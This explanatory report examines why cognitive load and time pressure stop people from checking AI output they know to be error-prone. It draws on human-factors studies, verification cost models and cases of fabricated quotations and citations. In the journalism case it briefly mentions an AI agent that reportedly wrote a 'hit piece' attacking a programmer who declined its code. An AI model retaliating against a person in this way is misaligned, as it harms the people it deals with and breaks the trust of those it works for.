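# How Cognitive Load and Time Pressure Keep People from Using What They Know about AI Errors

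## From knowing where an AI errs to acting on it

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually learn something about where it goes wrong. A lawyer learns that a chatbot may invent court cases, and a driver learns that the car's steering assistant handles roadworks poorly. In this report, error knowledge means a user's correct beliefs about the kinds of case the system tends to get wrong. A weak spot is a kind of case where the system errs much more often than it does elsewhere.

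Knowing where an AI errs helps only if people use that knowledge, and often they don't. Some accept an output they had good reason to doubt, and others reject good advice because the system has a bad reputation. Researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied both mistakes since at least the early 1990s. Much of their work concerns cognitive load and time pressure. Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited working memory and attention in use at a given moment. Working memory is the small store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds. Time pressure is having, or feeling one has, less time than the task would normally take.

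A case from journalism has most of the elements of this problem. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who said that an AI agent had written a "hit piece" on him after he declined its code. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written, and the site soon retracted it. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took the blame. He was the site's senior AI reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), and he knew better than most journalists that chatbots make things up. In April 2023 he had published a long article on why they do, which Willison (2023) recommended in the links page *7th April 2023*, mentioning that he had helped review it.

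Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints Edwards's account. He had been ill with COVID all week and was working from bed with a fever and very little sleep, adding material from Shambaugh's blog to a draft. He tried an experimental AI tool that was meant to extract verbatim passages. It refused because the blog post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases in his notes that he believed were quotations. "Being sick and rushing to finish", he did not compare them with the original, though the blog post was only a couple of pages long and checking would have been quick. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of the false quotations, about communities needing new "tools and norms". A text search of the blog for any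 phrase in it would have found nothing.

This is one man's explanation of his own mistake, given afterwards. He was ill, short of sleep and in a hurry all at once, so nobody can say which of these caused the mistake, though not knowing about AI errors probably wasn't the cause.

### Six steps, and what each one needs

To use what they know about where an AI errs, users have to recall it, recognize that it applies to the output at hand, decide to check, carry out the check, weigh the result, and override the AI if it is wrong. Verification, which means checking an output against evidence or one's own work before acting on it, is only the middle part of this sequence.

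| Step | Time | Working memory | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the weak spot | Almost none | Some, since the thought competes with the task for attention | It never comes to mind |
| See that this case is covered | Little | A fair amount, to hold the general rule and the details of the case together | The user takes a paraphrase for a copied quotation |
| Decide to check | Little | Some, to compare the price of a check with the risk | The user puts it off |
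| Carry out the check | Usually the most | Little for looking up a quotation, a lot for reworking a calculation | The user stops early or checks the wrong feature |
| Weigh the result | Some | A lot, to hold the output, the evidence and the reliability of each | The user explains a mismatch away |
| Override if needed | Little to reject, often a lot to produce a replacement | Some | The output stands because nobody has time to redo it |

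The entries are based on reasoning about what each step involves, not on an experiment that timed the steps, and some would change for a different task. They do suggest that cognitive load and time pressure interfere with different steps. Someone with plenty of time but too much on her mind may never think to check, while someone with a clear head and only a minute left may know a check is due but be unable to finish it.

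Small drops in accuracy at each step also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gets each of the six steps right nine times in ten and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance of getting all six right is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. If pressure lowers each step to eight in ten, that chance drops to about 26 per cent, even though the person knows as much about the AI's errors as before.

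Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, argued that operators can go wrong both when they decide whether to use an automated system and when they decide whether to monitor it for errors. The study examined both decisions with 253 undergraduates who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. The distinction matters because a person can make the right decision about use and the wrong one about monitoring. For example, using a chatbot to find candidate court cases may be sensible if somebody then looks them up.

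In one Alabama lawsuit, nobody acted on what they knew about AI errors, and different people failed at different steps. *Sanctions Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerns five false citations in two motions from the law firm Butler Snow. A partner, Matthew Reeves, got them from ChatGPT and verified none. He knew about such errors, or at least could easily have known, because in June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers that AI output can look perfectly researched and be wholly inaccurate, and had told them to check it fully. He admitted knowing that the firm restricted such tools. The colleague who filed the motions read Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors. He failed at the second step, because he didn't know that an AI had produced the citations and so had no reason to apply anything he knew about chatbots.

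The court did not attribute any of this to hurry. Reeves sent back one set of edits at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which suggests a heavy workload but doesn't prove it. People who know about AI errors evidently skip checks even when a court can identify no deadline. Research on pressure therefore has to measure how much pressure adds to a rate of skipped checks that is already above zero.

### Reliance, load and time pressure

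Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, however much or little a person says they trust it. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. To avoid both, a user must tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. High agreement with an accurate system is not evidence of that skill, because a person who accepts all of its advice will be right whenever the system is.

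The automation literature has older terms, misuse and disuse, for nearly the same things as overreliance and underreliance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring the better expected result. If an aid is right nine times in ten, and a person who would be right seven times in ten alone cannot tell which advice is bad, that person's best policy is always to follow the aid. One time in ten, this produces overreliance without misuse. When the same researchers measured misuse, however, they counted errors made when the aid was wrong, which is overreliance. A user who can recognise even some of the aid's errors has a better policy than always accepting its advice, and can fairly be faulted for not following it.

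Overreliance often results from automation bias, which is using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Heuristic acceptance or rejection means following or dismissing advice by a simple rule, without examining the case. Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, as Edwards did, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automation failed to flag.

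The clearest example of load without time pressure is also an omission error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 2016 email by Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, who had been testing the company's Autopilot driving system. McNeill wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use. He didn't mention an appointment or being in a hurry.

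The reverse would be a pharmacist who has only a few seconds to compare one label with one prescription while a courier waits at the door. The comparison is easy, and she has nothing else to keep in mind. Most real cases combine cognitive load and time pressure. In March 2026 Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina, resigned over a brief with fabricated quotations. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) reported that Renfer told the court he had lost an earlier draft, "felt panicked", had an AI rewrite it and filed the result thinking he had reviewed it. He also said that he had spread his attention too thin over several filings, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The Risks of AI in the Courtroom*. These details don't establish what he knew beforehand about AI fabrication, so the case illustrates reliance on AI under pressure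 in general.

Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, workload, task difficulty and stress can increase or reduce automation bias, so cognitive load and time pressure don't always make people rely more on AI.

### Not knowing better, and knowing better

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) gave three reasons why people might choose the worse option when they could either use a machine or do the job themselves. Operators may not realise that they have a choice, which is a recognition error. They may misjudge how good the two options are, which is an appraisal error. Or they may know which option is worse and take it anyway. The chapter called this an action error, but the group later settled on the term "intent error".

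To catch intent errors, the group had students look at some 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, in experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe from 1999. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. Students said whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence. Only then did they see the answer of a "contrast detector", a computer routine that supposedly scanned the same picture. At the end, the researchers told some of the students how many errors they and the machine had made. Students then had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the machine's on ten trials, which the researchers would draw at random afterward. Each correct answer would earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons.

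Among students who had just learned that the machine was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In another experiment from the same year, 67 per cent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

These large numbers need careful reading for two reasons. First, the money at stake was tiny. A student with 40 errors in 200 trials, facing a machine with 20, could expect to earn $4.00 from his own answers and $4.50 from the machine's, and might have thought it worth giving up fifty cents to rely on himself. Second, students may not have believed the feedback. Asked for their reasons in one of the 1999 experiments, 23 per cent wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. A student who doubts that the machine's record will hold has made an appraisal error, even if the feedback was clear, so 81 per cent is best read as an upper limit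 on intent errors in that setting. *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2025), a thesis built around simulated firing decisions, partly avoids this problem by giving participants advice from a machine that makes no errors, which leaves much less room for honest doubt about its record.

In both experiments from 1999, people refused to rely on a superior machine. The definition of an intent error also covers the opposite case, in which a user knows that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of task, knows that a check would be better, and accepts the output anyway. Intent errors matter most for people who already know where the AI errs, because warnings, training courses and accuracy figures can correct only appraisal errors. A user who already holds the correct belief gains little from hearing it again, unless hearing it at the right moment brings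 it back to mind.

That last possibility makes intent errors harder to separate from recognition errors. If Edwards thought of checking the quotations but didn't, he made an intent error. If he never thought of it, his lapse was closer to a recognition error, because he did not see a choice at that moment. An observer sees the same unchecked quotation either way, but a reminder would help with the recognition error, and more time would help with the intent error.

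Researchers have studied intent errors much less than appraisal errors. *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, a 2009 follow-up from Beck's group, describes the causes and prevention of intent errors as little understood. It proposes one cause, the "John Henry effect", named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The hypothesis predicts that the more invested people are in their own unaided performance, the less willing they will be to hand over to a machine that outperforms them. The motive is pride, which can have this effect even without a deadline or a second task.

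### Measuring load and reliance

Experimenters usually raise cognitive load by giving participants a second task, such as remembering a string of digits or listening for a tone, while they judge the AI's advice. Performance on the second task also gives a rough idea of how much capacity the main task left over. To create time pressure, experimenters set a time limit. The limit only creates pressure if it is shorter than the time people would otherwise take, so a careful study first measures how long the task takes without one.

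The usual questionnaire for asking people how loaded they felt is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the pace felt), performance, effort and frustration. Many researchers average them, but distinguishing load from time pressure requires the separate scales. A person who rates mental demand at 90 and temporal demand at 20 gets the same average as one who rates them the other way round, if their remaining answers match.

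On the reliance side, the most direct measure is agreement with wrong advice: of the cases in which the AI erred, in how many did the person go along with it? The trouble is that people make some of those mistakes unaided. For that reason many experimenters ask for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer, and look at who moved. For numerical estimates the standard measure of movement is the weight of advice:

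weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a person values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000, and settles on $275,000, they have moved $75,000 across a gap of $100,000. The weight of advice is the first number divided by the second, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the person's first estimate, because the divisor is then zero.

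Asking for a first answer also makes people do the work that a hurried user would skip. A companion experiment with the Fort Sill slides suggests how much this might matter. Students saw the machine's verdict before answering and could take as long as they liked, though the slide itself had gone. They erred on 27 per cent of the slides that the machine got wrong and on 13 per cent of those it got right. If the machine's mistakes did not happen to fall on the harder pictures, the advice caused that gap. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that seeing the advice first produces misuse and that committing to an answer first produces disuse. However, the experiments differed in more than the order, because students in one decided whether to use the advice slide by slide, while those in the other made a single choice at the end. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people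 answer before seeing the advice and only 4 showed the advice straight away (some did both), so the literature may understate how readily people accept advice when nothing makes them think first. Twenty of the studies also relied on novices, which leaves little direct evidence about experienced users.

Researchers can tell from agreement or weight of advice whether someone is using what he knows about an AI's errors only if they separate the cases where the AI tends to err from ordinary ones. Someone with a weight of advice of 0.6 on ordinary cases and 0.2 on error-prone ones is using what he knows. If the weight is 0.6 on both, he isn't using it, and if it is 0.2 on both, he is discounting the AI's advice everywhere and losing good advice along with the bad. A deadline or a second task could push him from the first pattern into either of the others. An average over all cases would show that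 his reliance had risen or fallen, but not that he had stopped telling the cases apart.

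## When a check is worth its cost

A user who accepts an AI's advice as readily on error-prone cases as on ordinary ones may have forgotten what he knows about its errors, or he may remember and have decided that checking isn't worthwhile. Telling which is true requires knowing when a check is worth making.

### A rule for a single check

Suppose a check takes c minutes, and a minute is currently worth w to the person who would make it. The check then costs w × c. Let p be the chance that the AI has made an error in this kind of case, d the chance that the check finds an error that is there, and L the loss from missing one. On average the check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

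p × d × L > w × c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the lowest error rate at which checking pays, the threshold p*:

p* = (w × c) ÷ (d × L)

What a user knows about AI errors affects only p. The other four quantities describe the user's situation, and any of them can change even if the user's beliefs about the AI don't.

In this example with invented figures, a paralegal uses an AI to summarise contracts. The AI errs on 2 per cent of ordinary contracts and on 30 per cent of those with handwritten changes. A check takes 6 minutes and finds nine errors in ten. A missed error causes 40 minutes more work later than correcting it now would. On a normal day w is 1, so everything can stay in minutes, and checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 6 ÷ (0.9 × 40), or about 17 per cent. A check saves an average of 0.72 minutes on an ordinary contract and 10.8 minutes on one with handwritten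 changes, so she checks only those with handwritten changes.

Knowing where the AI makes errors saves her time. If one contract in five has handwritten changes, the AI's overall error rate is 7.6 per cent. Someone who knew only that rate would check nothing, and would lose 4.8 minutes more than she does on each contract with handwritten changes.

Now a deadline doubles the value of a minute. The threshold rises to about 33 per cent, above the weak spot's 30 per cent, so she stops checking. Her beliefs haven't changed, but she now acts like someone who never learned about the weak spot.

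Distraction has a similar effect because it makes her miss errors. If she is also answering the phone and finds only half the errors she looks for, the threshold is 6 ÷ (0.5 × 40), or 30 per cent. At that point she has no reason to prefer checking to skipping.

| Situation | w | c (minutes) | d | Threshold | Net gain from checking a handwritten contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 17% | 4.8 minutes |
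| Deadline | 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 33% | −1.2 |
| Distraction | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 30% | 0 |
| Some of both | 1.5 | 6 | 0.7 | 32% | −0.6 |
| Deadline, shorter check | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 21% | 2.4 |

In the fourth row, neither pressure alone would have stopped her from checking. Changing only w, to 1.5, gives a threshold of 25 per cent, and changing only d, to 0.7, gives 21 per cent. An experiment that varied only one pressure might find no effect on checking and miss their combined effect.

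The deadline matters in this example because the 40 minutes of extra work come after it. If that work also had to be done before the deadline, L would double along with the cost of the check, and the threshold would stay at 17 per cent. Deadlines should therefore discourage checking most when people can put off the consequences of an error.

The rule leaves out two effects of checking. A check can lead a user to "correct" a summary that was right, which reduces the check's value, but it can also teach her something about the AI, which adds to it. The rule also compares checking only with accepting, although a user who expects an error in most cases may do better to ignore the AI and read the contract herself. In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman examined when to verify a decision aid, and later models include the choice to work by hand.

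### Checking faster before not checking

People short of time usually work faster before they give up. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, the report behind a 1988 journal article, studied how people choose between options when they can't look at everything. They began with a simulation that measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. They scored each strategy's accuracy from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for a thorough strategy that weights all of each option's features by importance and adds them up.

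Shortcuts did well even with unlimited time. When one feature mattered much more than the rest, picking the option that was best on that feature scored about 0.9 with about 40 per cent of the effort. Under a limit of 50 steps, the thorough strategy dropped to about 0.2 on one type of problem, largely because it ran out of steps before examining every option. A strategy that eliminates options feature by feature, starting with the most important, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Someone who uses the thorough strategy without enough time for it can therefore do worse than someone who takes a shortcut.

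Payne and colleagues then had 16 students at Duke University choose between gambles. The students uncovered each probability and payoff by moving a mouse over a box. Under a 15-second limit, they opened about 17 boxes per choice, compared with 35 with no limit, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome and tended to compare all the gambles on one feature before moving to the next. Their choices were worse under the limit at first, but about as good as without it by the second half of the session.

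Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also worked faster, but they showed only weak signs of concentrating on the most important information and no sign of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues inferred that people first speed up, then become selective, and change their method only when that isn't enough. They based this order on a comparison of two small groups, neither of which had an adviser. Users can accept an AI's answer at any moment with almost no effort, so they may switch to doing that sooner than the students switched strategies.

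The last row of the table shows that, under the doubled deadline, a three-minute look at the handwritten passages is worthwhile if it finds more than half of the errors. The paralegal is right to skip the full check, but she should still do the shorter one if it meets that threshold.

St. John, Manes and Osga turned this idea into a principle for software in 2002, in *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*. They were designing displays to help users choose which military aircraft should intercept an intruder, a task with many variables and little time. They reasoned that because reliability varies with conditions, users should check more deeply where the automation is known to be less reliable, and that a quick check should be easy enough for even an overburdened user. One of their examples is a car alarm that warns of short following distances but doesn't account for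 freshly oiled roads, where cars take longer to stop. A driver who knows this can watch the gap more closely on such roads and relax elsewhere.

Spending too long on a decision is also a mistake. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced what people could earn, which is close to raising w directly. People mostly adapted well, but under this pressure those who aimed for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those who aimed to save effort. A manager who tells hurried staff to be as accurate as possible may get the same result.

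### When machine advice creates work

All of this suggests that pressure makes people examine less. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) reached a more surprising conclusion using a mathematical model of a person with limited attention who gets a prediction from a machine.

In the model, attention has a price, λ (lambda), which is higher for someone who is rushed or juggling tasks. Take the simplest version, with no machine, in which the person must say whether something is sound or faulty and a right answer is worth 1. From the formula for choices that Boyacı and colleagues give in their proofs, it follows that the person stops looking altogether once her confidence in one answer reaches

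e^(1/λ) ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ))

This is 88 per cent when λ is 0.5 and 62 per cent when λ is 2. When people are busy, they act on hunches they would check if they were rested.

A machine's prediction changes how confident a reviewer is before she starts looking. Suppose a reviewer with a λ of 2 is 75 per cent sure that a contract is sound. That is above her limit of 62 per cent, so she approves the contract unread. If a machine then flags one clause and her confidence drops to 50 per cent, looking becomes worthwhile, and she works harder than she would have without the machine. Boyacı and colleagues found that even highly accurate machine input can increase effort, and that this happens when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

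In the model, machine input always improves overall accuracy, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human workload too*, although Gaskell (2023) notes that some types of error can become more common. These results assume an ideal decision-maker who directs attention exactly where it is most valuable. They give reason to doubt that pressure must always increase reliance, but they don't establish how often real people respond to a warning by checking more carefully.

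### Sudden changes in behaviour

The rule for a single check implies that a small change in pressure can have a large effect. The paralegal's threshold reaches 30 per cent when w reaches 1.8. If w rises from just below that value to just above it, she goes from checking every handwritten contract to checking none. Her manager would see her stop checking them on a day that was hardly busier than the day before.

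Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analysed such jumps in a fuller model. A worker chooses how often to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task by hand whenever she finds an error. With some letters changed to fit the ones used above, her expected cost is

cost = (1 − x) × W + x × [A + V(s) + p × φ(s) × W]

Here x is the probability that she delegates the task, W is her cost of doing it by hand, and A is the cost of running the AI. She checks with effort s, at a cost of V(s), and finds an existing error with probability φ(s). The final term is the cost of redoing the tasks in which she finds an error.

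She gains b from a correct result and loses ℓ from a wrong one. If q is her chance of getting the task right when she redoes it, checking a delegated task brings her

p × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × q − W] − V(s)

This has the same form as the paralegal's rule, with the square brackets in place of L. The brackets also include the time needed to fix an error, which a single number for L doesn't show separately. Finding an error is only useful if someone then fixes it, and a deadline makes the minutes spent fixing it count for more too. Suppose the paralegal's 40 minutes were 60 minutes of later trouble minus 20 minutes of correcting the summary now. If each minute spent now counts double, the correction counts as 40 minutes, L falls to 20, and the threshold rises from 17 to 67 per cent. She would then skip the check even if the AI were wrong half the time.

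In the model, the worker delegates either every task or none, because each delegated task adds the same expected benefit or loss. This all-or-nothing choice causes the jumps. Under the paper's default figures, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8, where 1 would mean that the task takes her no effort, does everything by hand while her ability to catch errors is below about 0.35 on the paper's scale. Just above that level, she delegates everything and checks with about three quarters of full effort. This small improvement in her ability to catch errors therefore lowers the chance of a correct result from 75 to about 74 per cent. Her employer is worse off, but she isn't, because she has saved herself some work.

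The jump would be smaller in many real jobs. Huang and colleagues show that it smooths out if each additional bit of delegation is more burdensome than the last. If workers can vary how thoroughly they check, their effort on delegated tasks also shrinks gradually to zero as checking becomes less worthwhile. Abrupt changes are most likely where a check is either done or not done, such as looking up whether a court case exists. In a version of the model with a fixed time budget, workers may not have enough time to check carefully or do the work by hand, which can push them towards delegation regardless of what they would prefer.

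Huang and colleagues used one clinician's records from a collection of chest X-ray readings to show how the model's quantities could be estimated, but they did not test the model. They counted a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. By that standard, the clinician working alone was right in 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician using the AI in 15. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. These results fit a clinician trading a little accuracy for speed, though the difference in accuracy is only two cases.

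### Mazes, explanations and pay

Experiments offer firmer evidence that people respond to how much effort a check takes. Earlier studies had mostly found that explaining an AI's answer didn't stop people from accepting wrong ones. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected this was because checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task. Estimating the calories in a photographed meal, for example, takes about as much effort as checking an AI's estimate for each ingredient.

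In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

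Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). The drawn path made no detectable difference on either. On hard mazes (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance, with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. A drawn path saves far more work in a maze with 2,500 squares than in one that people can solve at a glance.

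The format of the explanation also mattered. Some people got the path as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the path drawn, by 1.63 on the same scale for both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people with no explanation. Another 15 people saw the path turn blue wherever the AI had crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny and the comparison exploratory, but the result fits the rule, because the blue line brought c close to zero and d close to 1.

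The researchers also ran a study in which 114 people worked only on hard mazes, earning one cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was 0.93 lower at 50 cents (interval 0.41 to 1.46). In the last study, 76 people put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

The standard fee in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. The AI was wrong one time in five, so a perfect check on a 50-cent maze was worth ten cents, or 30 seconds of work at that rate. On a one-cent maze, it was worth less than a second. By the rule, almost nobody should have checked the one-cent mazes, so anyone who did presumably cared about something besides the bonus, such as getting the answer right.

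Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable feature of human thinking. The pay result supports this, since extra money does not make a maze easier. The difficulty result is more ambiguous, because some people may have tried to check a hard maze, lost their way and fallen back on the AI's answer. That would reflect a low d rather than a decision to skip the check.

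The studies also tested only part of the rule. Participants had no deadline, so the results provide little evidence about w. The researchers deliberately spread the AI's errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. Participants therefore had no weak spot to learn, and the findings concern reliance in general. The studies did not test whether people who do know a weak spot would still check the AI's work there when checking takes more effort.

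### Sensible and mistaken skipping

By the rule, the paralegal who skips the six-minute check under a deadline makes no mistake if no shorter check will do. Skipping it isn't an intent error either, because accepting the summary is the better option for her at that moment. Three in ten of her handwritten contracts still go out with a wrong summary. St. John and colleagues similarly argue that tired or overloaded users may reasonably rely on imperfect automation because it will probably do better than they would in that state.

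Skipping a check is a mistake when the decision rests on a wrong figure, and the easiest figure to get wrong is p, the error rate. With a 30 per cent error rate, three handwritten contracts in a row will come out without errors about a third of the time. If the paralegal takes such a run as a sign that the rate has fallen to 15 per cent, she will stop checking even on a quiet day. She will then miss the errors that would have shown her the rate was still higher, until one causes trouble.

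People can underestimate or overestimate d. Someone who assumes she would never spot a subtle error may skip a check that would have found it. Someone who overestimates d may glance at a summary and count it as checked. If a two-minute glance finds one error in ten, it saves an average of 1.2 minutes on a handwritten contract, which is less time than it takes. The glance may also lead colleagues to think nobody else needs to look.

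A sense of urgency can make a worthwhile check seem to take too much time. Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, needed only a few minutes to compare his quotations with a short blog post. Suppose the check took five minutes and had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false quotation, and that missing one would lose him just one 40-hour week of work, a very low estimate given that he lost his job. The check was then worth doing if p, the chance of a false quotation, was above about 0.2 per cent. Even if illness and hurry had made each minute ten times as valuable, the threshold would have been about 2 per cent. He seems to have underestimated p, since he believed that his notes contained the blogger's exact words. Other people skip a check without estimating anything, because they never stop to think about it.

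Sometimes a person has every figure right but skips the check because the loss would fall on someone else. Suppose the paralegal would lose only 10 of the 40 minutes and a colleague would lose the other 30. Her threshold on a normal day is then 6 ÷ (0.9 × 10), or 67 per cent, so she skips the weak spot. This saves her time but loses the firm 4.8 minutes per handwritten contract. Huang and colleagues assume such a gap between worker and institution throughout, and find that more workers check when the institution can observe verification and rewards it.

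Better AI makes this problem harder. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate on summaries of handwritten contracts from 30 to 10 per cent. That is below the paralegal's normal threshold for checking, 17 per cent, so she is right to stop checking even if she bears the whole loss from missed errors. Before the upgrade, she caught nine in ten errors, so 3 per cent of the summaries went out wrong. Now 10 per cent do. She still benefits, because the average time she loses to checks and missed errors falls from 7.2 minutes per contract to 4. But a client who relies on the summaries and gets none of the time saved is worse off. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at catching its errors, because they are tempted to delegate more.

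After the upgrade, what she knows about the AI's errors is also out of date. If she still believes the old figure of 30 per cent, she will keep making a check that is no longer worthwhile, wasting 2.4 minutes on each handwritten contract.

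## Fast and slow thinking about AI advice

The rule for a single check assumes that the user asks herself whether a check is worth making. Often she doesn't, because an answer is already on the screen and nothing about it looks wrong. Psychologists commonly explain such lapses with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, low-effort thinking from slower thinking that takes attention. Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous as "System 1" and "System 2" in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

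In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Anyone who does the arithmetic finds that the ball costs 5 cents.

In the most common version of the theory, an answer comes to mind first, together with a feeling of how right it is. If that feeling is strong and nothing raises a doubt, the person gives the answer. If something raises a doubt, she may switch to slower thinking. She then has to hold back the first answer, keep the facts in working memory, work out an alternative and compare the two. That takes time, and someone using her working memory for something else may be unable to do it. Even an unhurried person may put her effort into justifying the answer she already has.

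AI advice can replace that first answer (the researchers Shaw and Nave go further and call the AI a "System 3"). The paralegal doesn't need a hunch about a contract, because she can read the AI's fluent summary in seconds. She still has to recall what she knows about handwritten changes and see that it applies, which is slower thinking unless she has had a lot of practice. If the theory is right, load and time pressure make it harder for her to use what she knows about the AI's errors, while the AI's answer stays just as easy to accept.

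### Reading statements marked as false

The best-known evidence for this imbalance comes from experiments that didn't involve AI. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived a seventeenth-century disagreement. Descartes held that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza held that people accept a claim as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, distraction should interfere with rejecting false claims but not with accepting true ones.

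Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 by teaching people the meanings of invented words. Participants saw a sentence such as "A suffa is a cloud", followed by the word "true" or "false", and on some trials they had to respond to a tone straight afterwards. In a later memory test, described by Mandelbaum (2014) in *Thinking is Believing*, they were right about 55 per cent of the true statements without the tone and 58 per cent with it. For false statements, the tone lowered the figure from 55 to 35 per cent.

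Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, then looked at whether such mistakes affect decisions. People acted as trial judges and read aloud two crime reports that crawled across a screen. Black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Some readers also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Afterwards everyone recommended a prison term of between 0 and 20 years. Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* (2007) gives the averages:

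| Readers | False statements made the crime look worse | False statements made the crime look milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not busy | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 |
| Busy | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 |

If readers had ignored the red text, it would have made no difference to the prison sentences they gave. It made a difference of about one year among readers who could concentrate and more than five among busy readers. Nearly all of that increase came from statements that made a crime look worse, while the excuses affected both groups about equally. A general tendency to accept whatever one reads doesn't explain this imbalance.

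In another experiment, Gilbert and his colleagues gave people false information about a college student and hurried some of them instead of distracting them. The false information affected how much the hurried readers liked the student. The researchers concluded that load and time pressure both prevent people from "unbelieving" what they automatically believed while reading.

These readers had an advantage over most people who use AI, because the colour of the text showed them exactly which statements to discount. The paralegal has to work that out herself, but she knows a good deal about contracts, whereas the readers knew nothing else about the crimes. The experiments therefore support a mechanism that could stop people from using what they know about an AI's weak spots, but none of the participants had learned where an AI tends to go wrong.

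An experiment by Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff in 1985 comes closer to a general warning about an unreliable adviser. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and got feedback after each answer. They had been told beforehand that the feedback would be bogus, yet their estimates of how well they had done still followed it. Mandelbaum proposes that they believed the feedback automatically and, in a fairly fast task, lacked the energy to override it. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, suggests that they may instead have forgotten to apply the warning.

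### Replications and failures

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov argued in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that people can understand a statement without believing it. They noted that it is hard to remember that a statement is false if its falsehood implies nothing else. Being told that a suffa is not a cloud, for example, doesn't tell a listener what a suffa is. But if it's false that a man owns a phone, a listener can draw conclusions about how he lives. When they used statements like this, interrupting people did not make them worse at remembering that the statements were false.

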